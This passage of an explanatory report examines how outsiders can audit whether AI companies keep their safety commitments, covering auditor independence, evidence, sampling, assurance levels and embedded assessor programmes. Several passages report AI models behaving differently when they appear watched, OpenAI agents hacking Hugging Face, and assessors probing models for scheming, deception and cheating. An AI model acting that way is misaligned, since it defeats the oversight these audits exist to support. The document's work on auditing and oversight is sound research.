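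Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that access alone may not be enough. They distinguish taking part in an evaluation from having authority over it. In their view, an independent evaluator can choose what to test, publish without restriction, keep testing as new models appear, and look for serious faults without losing access. An academic who relies on free credits from an AI company might meet the first two conditions but not the others.

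They applied this test to 12 African evaluation projects and to three joint exercises by government AI institutes. In the African projects, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computers, funding or model access they needed never achieved more than partial independence. Governments can have the same problem. For a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers created tasks about fraud and phishing, but Britain and Singapore led the exercise, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models. The study lists the EU's AI Office as a participant that ran tests others had designed. The samples are small, and the study relied on public documents and looked at model evaluations. But the same conditions apply to compliance reviews, because a reviewer who can lose access to a company's records after one critical report is not independent either.

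### Which audits have led to change?

Supporters of outside auditors with no contract can point to audits that brought about change. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with examples of audits by journalists, campaign groups, law firms, consultancies and governments. Journalists' audits had the greatest impact, leading to lawsuits, regulatory action and changes to products. Campaign groups also often succeeded. For instance, the American Civil Liberties Union won a court order that stopped an algorithm from cutting welfare payments to people with developmental disabilities in Idaho. Academic audits often had unclear effects, as did most of the consultancies' work.

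This comparison probably makes the outsiders look more effective than they are. Journalists publish their findings and report what happened next, whereas consultancies usually keep their work confidential. If a consultancy persuaded a client to fix a faulty product, nobody else might ever hear about it. Journalists can also choose targets they have already received complaints about. Some of the clearest successes, including the Idaho case, were against public agencies, which may be easier to challenge in court than private companies.

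Birhane and colleagues found that an audit's goal, target, scope and communication could matter much more than the type of auditor, and that audits with specific demands tended to achieve more. A hired auditor who identifies a broken commitment and says what the company should do about it might therefore have more effect than an academic who publishes general findings about bias. Regulators with enforcement powers also got results. Britain's data protection regulator, for example, fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

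### Audit-washing

Audit-washing means using a weak or narrow audit to appear accountable. Critics argue that this can make a weak audit worse than none. Suppose a company's safety framework contains 40 promises, and the company hires a firm to check the 10 easiest. The firm does honest work and finds that the company kept all 10. The company then advertises that independent auditors confirmed its compliance. Customers and politicians relax, and the pressure for a public inspector fades.

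Raji and colleagues think this has already happened in AI. They cite the hiring-software company HireVue and the facial recognition company Clearview AI. Clearview claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a method that the American Civil Liberties Union had used, but the claim did not address the legal challenges over how Clearview had obtained its photographs of people's faces. A company can therefore exploit even a method that its critics designed. Raji and colleagues add that an audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a company auditing itself if the company picks and pays the auditor, controls the scope and access, and has to do little afterwards.

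They nevertheless want more audits, with precise standards and public results. An auditor should answer a narrow question, such as whether an advertising system breaks a particular clause of housing law, rather than whether it is biased. A public register would hold at least a summary of every audit, so a company could not hide a bad report or exaggerate a good one. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluations may become "a checkbox exercise" without measurement standards, channels for reporting failures and a duty to fix them.

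The evidence from other industries is encouraging but mixed. One study that Raji and colleagues cite found that the accounting firm PwC missed several major violations when it audited other companies' operations, partly because managers screened the information and interviews beforehand. Confidentiality also prevented outside researchers from checking the work. One study found that publishing food inspection results improved compliance, but others found no benefit. Overly detailed standards can also lead auditors to tick boxes instead of using their judgment.

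For accountability commitments, a fairly simple remedy could be for the register to state which version of a safety framework the auditor used, which promises were checked, which were left out and what evidence the company refused to provide. Anyone could then see that the company in the example had submitted only 10 of its 40 promises. The White House accord requires neither a common standard nor a published report, so its signatories could audit-wash without breaking it.

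A register would help less against a company that promises very little. Readers could compare its framework with its rivals' and see that it promised less, but no auditor, public or private, could find it in breach of commitments it hadn't made. Only a law or outside pressure could make it promise more.

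## How compliance with a commitment can be verified

A public register of audits would be useful only if auditors had good ways to check commitments. In 2025, Homewood and colleagues found no practical guidance on how an outsider should check whether an AI company follows its safety framework, so they wrote some. Their guidance is for hired auditors, but an internal auditor or a public inspector would follow much the same steps. The reviewer chooses which commitments to check, turns them into criteria that the company can meet or miss, agrees on access, gathers evidence, reaches a judgment, reports it and follows up.

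Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to keep the risks low. A reviewer who checks only compliance has to take the company's commitments as given.

### Turning a promise into criteria

Safety frameworks mix firm promises with aims and explanations, so the reviewer starts by listing the commitments. If there isn't time to check them all, the reviewer should probably begin with those that determine whether a model gets released. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential risks.

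The simplest way to assess a commitment is to grade it as written, for example as "compliant", "partially compliant" or "noncompliant". This takes little work, and outsiders can easily compare the grades with the published framework. But if a company has promised to "solicit internal and external feedback" on a report, two honest reviewers might disagree about whether an email to one friendly professor counts.

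A more precise method is to translate each commitment into controls, which are policies, procedures or technical measures that change a risk. Homewood and colleagues use the example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. A company wants its safety case to stay accurate after it releases a model, and it sets up five controls:

- two employees monitor the safety case;
- the engineer on call has a procedure for escalating incidents;
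- product managers have a system for sorting users' feedback;
- staff review the possible threats every quarter;
- staff meet to discuss the safety case after each release.

The reviewer tests a random selection of these controls and answers yes or no for each. Finance and technology companies already use this method widely. It costs more than grading the framework directly. The company itself or a firm it has hired usually writes the controls, and whoever writes them has a lot of influence over the result. All five controls could be in place while the safety case was badly out of date, so a good reviewer would also consider whether the controls are enough to achieve their purpose.

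Homewood and colleagues also describe grading the maturity of a company's processes on a five-level scale. If a company promises to forecast when its models will reach dangerous abilities, the lowest level means it makes few or no forecasts. At the middle level, often the target, it makes them consistently and managers use them. The researchers think such grading probably goes beyond a compliance review, because the company has to define several levels when only one corresponds to keeping the promise.

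Even a promise that sounds precise needs interpretation before anyone can verify it. If a company promises to run a particular hacking test before every release, the reviewer first has to establish what counts as a release. Brundage and colleagues point out that frontier developers maintain many versions of their models, including previews for partners, versions adapted for one customer and internal tools that may have wider permissions than the public product. The company might have tested its flagship model carefully and none of the others.

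The reviewer also has to decide what "run" and "before" mean. If the company finishes the test an hour before the release and nobody reads the results, it has kept the promise as worded. Reasonable criteria would be that every release has a report of the named test, that the company tested the version it released, and that it finished the test before the release. The company can clearly fail any of these. If the reviewer thinks someone should also have read the results, that belongs in the recommendations, because the company didn't promise it.

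### Choosing a reviewer and agreeing on access

No type of firm is strong on everything, so Homewood and colleagues suggest combining them. A company could hire several firms separately, hire a consortium, or hire one firm that subcontracts the rest of the work. Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit, which would prevent firms from blaming each other for mistakes.

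Homewood and colleagues also put together three packages, from a minimal review to a comprehensive one. Companies can mix them.

| | Minimal | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four accounting firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm and several specialists |
| Evidence | High-level documents, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also written procedures, internal reports and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
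| Criteria | The framework as written | A short set of controls | A detailed set of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary of the findings |
| What customers, industry bodies and governments learn privately | Nothing more | A summary | Detailed results |
| If the company is in breach | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in more key areas |
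| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

They think leading companies could manage either of the first two packages for their first review. But the minimal package would be nearly useless for checking the promise about the hacking test. The reviewer might read in the board minutes that directors had discussed testing, but would not see the test reports. The public would learn only that a review had taken place, even if the reviewer had found serious breaches.

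Some combinations also make little sense. An evaluation firm adds little if it sees only organisation charts, and a reviewer can't test detailed controls without detailed evidence.

The company and the auditors then have to agree on access. Brundage and colleagues want the agreement to specify what auditors may examine, how they may store it and who will quickly settle disputes, so that a company can't obstruct the audit by arguing about each request. Auditors could read sensitive files on the company's premises or on laptops that it monitors. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should draw an "adverse inference", meaning they count the refusal against the company. Financial auditors have established rules for such cases. Without a similar rule, a company that had skipped a test would be better off withholding the file than handing it over.

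### What each kind of evidence can show

Homewood and colleagues sort evidence into four types, each of which can reveal things that the others miss.

| Type of evidence | Examples | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, statements signed by managers | Who was responsible and what the company intended | Whether staff did what the company intended |
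| Procedural | Written procedures, internal reports, approval emails | Whether a procedure existed and staff recorded following it | Unwritten habits and discussions that staff kept out of the files |
| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings, watching a task from start to finish | How people work in practice | Anything staff have forgotten or won't admit |
| Technical | System logs, test results, access to the model | Whether safeguards work, and what ran and when | Why people made their decisions |

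For the hacking test, the reviewer would mainly need the test reports and the emails approving each release. System logs could confirm that the test ran on the date in the report. The reviewer could also repeat a few tests to see whether the results were plausible. Comparing the tested model statistically with the one customers use would catch a company that tested one version and released another.

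Access to the model is less useful for verifying compliance with a commitment than the debate about AI auditing might suggest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's design and the finished model. Developers can use the same data or procedure to produce models that behave very differently, so only the finished model provides firm evidence of how it behaves. Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should at least be able to send the model questions of their choice and read its answers. This is a good argument about model evaluations, but they acknowledge that such access can't reveal the developers' intentions or whether they followed best practice.

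Records of how a company trained its system can reveal decisions that are hard to see from outside. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 began weighting emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes when it ranked posts. Its data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur think an earlier audit of the training procedure might have pushed the company to justify the weights or drop them.

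Tests of a finished model have another weakness. A study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, published by the non-profit lab Transluce in August 2026, found that frontier models can behave differently depending on who appears to be interacting with them. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, recommends also sampling a model's behaviour when nothing indicates that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling random interactions doesn't help auditors to anticipate new problems. This disagreement doesn't affect whether a company ran a promised test, but uncertainty about how models behave outside tests makes a passed test less reassuring.

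The records needed to verify compliance may not exist. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists incomplete documentation and poor logging among the main obstacles to AI audits. Developers often work on several projects at once and regard documentation as slow and optional, so a company may have run every test and still be unable to prove it.

A company can also choose which records to keep or show. *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, by Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova, draws on interviews with 19 legal and civil society experts about the documents that companies publish on their AI systems. One of their concerns was that companies would showcase their most laudable models instead of the risky ones. Most of these experts were lawyers, researchers and campaigners, not people who build AI. They were discussing published documents, but a company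 could be just as selective with the files it gives a reviewer.

### Documents or people?

Chiodo told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily", and that an auditor with a million documents can achieve no more than one with none. An employee can explain which documents matter, or mention a meeting that nobody recorded. Chiodo also wants the audit team to have an expert for every role in the development team, because auditors can't judge work they don't understand.

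Others put less trust in what people say. Brundage and colleagues associate heavy reliance on formal statements by the company's staff with weaker audits, and want auditors to use direct evidence instead where they can. They still recommend interviews, partly to learn how decisions in practice differ from written policy. Homewood and colleagues would start a minimal review with documents and perhaps a few interviews with senior executives, because this is cheap and exposes few secrets.

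Employees may not be frank because they fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, or think that speaking up will change nothing. Those whose shares will rise in value if a model comes out on time also have a financial reason to keep quiet, and one study found that groups may act dishonestly when they share a reward. Anonymous surveys, private interviews, protection for whistleblowers and a clear statement of what confidentiality agreements allow could help.

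Whether records or employees' accounts are better evidence depends on the commitment. If a company has promised to finish a test by a certain date, a dated report and a matching system log are stronger evidence than anyone's memory. But if it has promised to consider seriously whether its safeguards are adequate, the people in the room are the best witnesses, because the minutes may record a discussion that was only for show. Even when checking whether tests were finished on time, a reviewer might need an employee to reveal that a release is missing from the files.

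### What a sample of releases can show

Suppose the company with the hacking test has logged 200 releases, and 10 of them broke the promise. The reviewer has time to examine 30 closely and picks them at random. The chance that the first one is compliant is 190 in 200. If it is, the chance for the next is 189 in 199, and so on. Multiplying the 30 fractions gives a chance of about 19% that the whole sample is compliant, so the reviewer has about an 81% chance of catching at least one breach.

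| How the reviewer gets the 30 releases | Breaches | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the log | 10 of the 200 | 81% |
| At random from the log | 2 of the 200 | 28% |
| At random from the log | 1 of the 200 | 15% |
| The company picks them | 10 of the 200 | Possibly zero |
| At random from the log | All missing from the log | Zero |

If a reviewer examines 30 of 200 releases and all 30 are compliant, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 18 of the 200 broke the promise. If 10 of the 200 broke it, the reviewer would have to examine 51 releases to have a 95% chance of catching at least one breach.

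Sampling isn't always necessary. A computer could compare the dates of all 200 test reports with the release dates in a few seconds. The reviewer could then use a sample only for slower checks, such as repeating tests or interviewing the people who ran them.

If the company picks the 30 releases, the size of the sample hardly matters. It has 190 compliant releases to choose from, so even a sample of 150 might contain no breaches. This can happen without dishonesty, because an employee asked for examples may send those with the tidiest files, which are probably the ones where everything went well.

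Releases missing from the log are the hardest problem. A reviewer who examines all 200 entries will learn nothing about a 201st release that was left out, so the reviewer also has to check the log against records the company made for other purposes, such as public announcements, the names of the versions customers used, or bills for computing power. Brundage and colleagues recommend comparing public with private documents and keeping detailed accounts of how the company uses its computers. They admit that such accounting is technically difficult and that auditors doing less thorough audits will have to trust the company's figures.

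### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers of an audit can tell how much to rely on it. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Most of what the company says |
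| 2: Moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for this model | That the areas sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| 3: High | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
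| 4: Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company has respected agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat or broken well-tested cryptography |

At level 1, auditors can spot obvious differences between a company's policy and its documents, but not between the documents and what staff do. A serious compliance review therefore needs at least level 2, where auditors look for error and negligence. They can discover sloppy work or a favourable selection of test results, but probably not a release that the company has deliberately kept off the log, because finding fraud takes much more access.

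At level 3, auditors could examine any system or decision and watch major decisions as they happen. Level 4 would add unannounced inspections, logs that nobody can secretly alter, and several teams of auditors working independently. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, but thought they might become feasible during 2027 if large investments began soon.

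Rival companies that agreed to slow down would want to rule out deception by one another, which level 2 can't do. Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party wouldn't rely on even level 3 when the stakes were very high. The embedded assessors in Amodei's plan could check many safety commitments with today's methods, but a limit on AI progress would be much harder to verify.

The levels also differ in how much of the company an auditor examines. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an auditor can be right about one model but give a misleading impression of the company. The company might change a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous in combination. The company might also protect its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed on an internal server.

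### Reaching a verdict

Suppose 27 of the 30 sampled releases have complete records and three have no test report. Staff are sure they ran the tests but can't find the files. The reviewer now has to decide whether this evidence shows that the company broke its promise.

Whether the three missing files show a breach depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption stands until there is enough evidence against it, much like a presumption in law. If the reviewer presumes that the company complied, the missing files may not be enough evidence of a breach, but if the company has to show that it complied, it has failed three times. Homewood and colleagues also allow the reviewer to conclude that there is too little information to decide. This seems the fairest verdict on the three releases, provided that the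 reviewer's report says so prominently. Otherwise a company would have a reason to keep poor records.

The company and the auditor should agree on the rules for judging compliance before anyone sees the evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success in advance, as scientists do, so that they can't adjust them to fit the results. Before the report is final, the company should have a chance to correct factual errors and add evidence, and the auditor should record the company's objections. If the company disagrees with the conclusion, it could go to arbitration, which would be better than pressuring the auditor privately.

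### Who reads the report

Homewood and colleagues give companies four options for what to disclose: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report with planned improvements. Secrecy may lead employees to speak more openly, and it keeps thieves from learning whom to target for the company's secrets. Nuclear power plants use a similar arrangement. A plant may announce that the World Association of Nuclear Operators has reviewed it, but the findings are confidential, so the public learns almost nothing about whether the plant is safe.

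Outsiders learn more from a summary, but they may suspect the company of leaving out bad news. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the reviewer write it. Brundage and colleagues would let the company publish it, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. They would give the full report to the board, the relevant executives and sometimes regulators, and let other employees read a lightly redacted version. Every report should also state its level of assurance.

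### Following up

If the reviewer finds a breach, the company must decide whether to delay releases or other work until it fixes the problem. Homewood and colleagues recommend defining in advance which breaches will cause a delay and what the company will delay. Otherwise managers will make that decision when a launch is close and they have the strongest reason to call the breach minor. Even with such a rule, the company may rush out an inadequate fix to proceed. The reviewer should therefore return to check the fix rather than just accept a letter saying the work is done.

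The timing of a review affects what reviewers find. A company that can choose the date may wait until its records look good. With annual reviews, employees may behave unusually well for a few weeks each year. Homewood and colleagues point out that this tendency would be useful if reviews were tied to major releases, because staff would be most careful when it matters most. But companies are likely to resist anything that could delay a release, and problems might go unnoticed during a long gap between releases.

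A verdict can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each verdict to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model's version and safety settings, and to lapse automatically if these change significantly. In a compliance review, this matters most for continuing promises, such as keeping a safeguard in place. But a finding that a company tested a particular model before releasing it will stay true.

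### Promises too vague to break

A company can't be caught breaking a commitment that doesn't require it to do anything. Homewood and colleagues cite a 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, in which the company said it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. Anthropic would comply with this clause whether it consulted 50 experts or none. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such clauses with if-then commitments, which state the conditions under which the company will consult someone.

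The promises in Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, vary widely in strength. When it introduced version 3.0 in February, Anthropic (2026) promised to publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, which anyone can check from the publication dates. The other recent examples in this table come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

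| Wording | Could a reviewer find a breach? |
|---|---|
| The company will publish a risk report every three to six months | Yes, by comparing dates |
| It will keep filters at least as robust as its original ones | Yes, but only by testing them |
| It will publish safety goals that are "not hard commitments" | It could fail to publish them, but missing a goal would not be a breach |
| Developers should make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophes significantly more likely | No, because this is a recommendation to the whole industry, and people may disagree about what makes an argument strong |
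| The company "may also solicit external expert input" | No |

A commitment can be vague for good reason. Anthropic says in version 3.4 that AI is developing too quickly for it to specify years ahead which tests and safeguards will be needed. Asking for a convincing argument instead leaves room for better methods. The company acknowledges the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment looks like.

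If-then commitments can be hard to check too. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards once a model reached certain levels of ability, but the company found these levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't easily argue that the risk is low, but the tests aren't enough to show that the risk is high. More thorough laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the results arrive.

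Anthropic says that in doubtful cases it applied the safeguards anyway. A reviewer could confirm that they were in place by a certain date, but would struggle to say whether a company that hadn't applied them was in breach. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says Anthropic rewrote the policy partly because reaching a higher level would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached that level.

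### Promises that change

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several shortfalls. It had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had also run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. The company judged that these shortfalls had posed at most a minimal risk, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

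Doubling the deadline may have been sensible. Anthropic said the extra three days had produced better tests, and a deadline that encourages rushed work isn't worth keeping. But a company that doubles a deadline after missing it could also be making its promises easier to keep. An outside reviewer could have checked whether the tests improved and whether the list of shortfalls was complete, since the public has only Anthropic's word for both.

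Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so an annual review might have to apply different criteria to releases a few weeks apart. The company makes such a review easier by publishing old versions and a log of changes, and any other company with a safety framework could do the same.

The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund explain that this wording implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready, and that version 3.0 of the policy no longer contains it. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. It kept its safeguards and turned some of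 its more demanding promises into recommendations for the whole industry.

Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but later viewed it more positively. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. They point out that the old promise was weaker than many people believed, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. A reviewer who took the criteria only from the main text would have held the company to a stricter promise than it had made.

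The new version still provides for a yearly outside review of whether Anthropic has followed its main procedural commitments. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request an outside review of the risk reports, and the reviewers have needed its approval. But Williams and Freund object that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

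An outsider who reviews Anthropic's compliance in 2027 could truthfully report that the company had kept every promise, even if it had released a model that its old policy would have required it to hold back. The report would be more informative if it also listed every commitment the company had weakened since the last review and checked the company's conduct against the old wording. The public would then know whether the company had done anything its old commitments ruled out, even though that would no longer count as a breach.

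## Whether auditors chosen and paid by the company can be independent

An auditor can follow every step of a compliance review and still go easy on the company. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public learns. Experiments in other industries suggest that letting a company choose its auditor does more harm than letting it pay the auditor. The agreements that AI companies made with outside assessors in autumn 2026 leave that choice to the companies.

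### How an auditor loses independence

Selection can bias audits even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 30% chance of passing a borderline company. If the company can sound out four auditors before hiring one, and they judge independently of each other, there is a 76% chance that at least one leans towards a pass, and the company can hire that one. Auditors also know that the company will choose again next year, which gives them a reason to resolve doubts in its favour.

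Much of the influence a company gains by paying its auditor comes from deciding whether to hire that auditor again. The company can't easily take back a fixed fee, but it can hire someone else next year. A fee that depended on the result would be worse, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) rules this out for its assessors. Non-profits that refuse fees have a weaker version of the same problem, because they want the company to give them access again and can't do much of their research without it.

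An auditor's other business with a client can matter more than the audit fee. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work for it, so a harsh audit would have put both at risk. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts, and US law now bars auditors of listed companies from selling those clients many kinds of consulting. Some of the AI auditors Schiff and colleagues interviewed in 2022 had a similar conflict, since they also built models for companies they audited.

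Even if a company doesn't influence the auditor's judgment, it can still limit the audit to its best product or block publication of the findings.

The last danger is familiarity, which especially threatens embedded assessors because they work beside the people they assess. Amodei's precedent for them is the supervisors who work inside banks, but it is only partly reassuring. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision of banks before the financial crisis and found that its staff had been too deferential. One employee told Beim they had seen supervisors adopt the bank's point of view within three weeks. The banks had not chosen these supervisors, so familiarity can compromise a public inspector's independence too.

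### Experiments with auditors in other industries

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Certain polluting plants there have to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Traditionally each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative over two years with 473 plants. They randomly put about half of the plants under a new system with several changes:

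- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot). The true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within a limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad firms with good ones. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution.

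This is unusually strong evidence that the way a company hires its auditor can corrupt the result. But Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. That matters for AI companies, because some of these changes would be much easier to make than others.

*Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* reports a more recent behavioural experiment on auditors who check whether suppliers behave responsibly. Participants playing auditors saw imperfect information about a supplier's practices and decided what to report, with real money at stake. The experiment varied whether the supplier chose the auditor, paid the auditor or both. Auditors were more lenient when the supplier both chose and paid them, especially if the information suggested that its practices were poor. They were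 no more lenient when the supplier paid them but did not choose them.

The researchers also looked for the reason and found that participants whom the supplier had chosen were no more likely to believe that it behaved well. They seem to have been returning a favour rather than deceiving themselves. If real auditors behave the same way, giving them more evidence will not make them stricter, because they already suspect the truth. Better access to an AI company's records would help an auditor find a breach but might not make the auditor report it.

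An experiment with participants playing auditors cannot reproduce the position of a firm that gets a third of its income from one client, and payment may well matter more to such a firm. The Gujarat results can't rule this out, because the new system changed payment as well as selection. Even so, the two experiments together make a reasonable case for changing selection first, and an AI company could keep paying for its audits as long as someone else picked the auditor.

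Repeating the auditor's checks, as the engineers did in Gujarat, would work better for AI commitments that leave dated records than for those that call for judgment. If two auditors disagreed about whether a company had seriously considered its safeguards, they might just have different standards.

### Two audits of hiring software

Companies that sell hiring software faced these problems several years before developers of frontier models did. One of them, pymetrics, sold short computer games that employers used to screen job applicants. It promised to check its models for bias before employers used them, following a rule of thumb in US employment law that every group's pass rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. If 50% of men pass, for example, at least 40% of women should.

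In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined pymetrics' source code and concluded that the company ran these checks properly. This was close to a compliance review, and the outside researchers, from Northeastern University, saw code that no journalist could have obtained. But pymetrics funded the audit, and several of its employees, including its chief executive, were co-authors of the paper. The audit also did not establish whether the games predict who will be good at a job. There is no sign that the result was wrong, but a sceptical reader has to trust that the company's role in framing the question and writing the paper did not affect the conclusion.

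The other company, HireVue, hired Cathy O'Neil's firm ORCAA to audit software that assesses applicants from recorded interviews. In January 2021 HireVue announced that, according to the audit, its assessments worked "as advertised" on fairness and bias. Engler (2021), then at the Brookings Institution, read the report and, in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable*, accused HireVue of misrepresenting it. The audit had covered only one use, a ready-made assessment for people early in their careers, and had not examined the analysis of applicants' faces, which critics had attacked most. HireVue also required people to accept its conditions before they could read the report.

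HireVue looks worse than pymetrics here, although none of its employees is known to have helped write the report. The pymetrics paper stated exactly what the researchers had tested, so readers could see how little it proved about the rest of the product. HireVue controlled the announcement, and most people would have read only that. An auditor therefore needs the right to correct a client in public as well as to publish a report.

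### Employee-like access

The frontier companies began to let outside assessors in before any of them had promised to. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, staff from METR and the non-profit Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of the second visit. The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

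The promises that Amodei and Altman made on 12 September went further. An assessor with the "employee-like access" that Altman offered could presumably read internal messages, talk to staff in person and follow up anything odd. The company would then have less control over the scope of an assessment, even if it had chosen the assessor.

OpenAI soon published four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers usually allow this, because disclosing an unfixed vulnerability helps attackers. A delay makes much less sense when the problem is a broken commitment. If the company skipped a test before a release in June, it cannot undo that in September, and a delay would mainly give it time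 to prepare its defence.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. The table draws on the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and those in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

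| Assessor | What it will assess | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The models' internals, which it analyses with its own software |
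| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Versions of the model saved during that run, with records of training, tests and monitoring |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning, selected tests and many past transcripts |

None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its accountability commitments. Apollo comes closest, because it will test specific claims, such as the claim that training did not reward models for undermining their developers. OpenAI still presents the programme as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, finds this plausible but notes that the announcement doesn't mention Altman's much stronger promise. The accord calls for an outside assessment of controls,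 monitoring and detection. A second METR assessment, covering OpenAI's monitoring, would fit that description best, but OpenAI and METR had agreed to it only provisionally.

Goodfire's role is the least independent of the four, and probably the most useful to OpenAI's engineers. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but a firm that has discussed a sale with a company would be an awkward choice to audit that company.

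Apollo Research has a different tie, its earlier joint work with OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this work, which included tests of training methods meant to stop models from scheming (covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend). This experience makes Apollo unusually well qualified, but it also means that Apollo may have to assess models trained with methods it helped to test. In addition, one of Apollo's founding members, Mikita Balesni, worked at OpenAI until October.

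### What the assessors may publish

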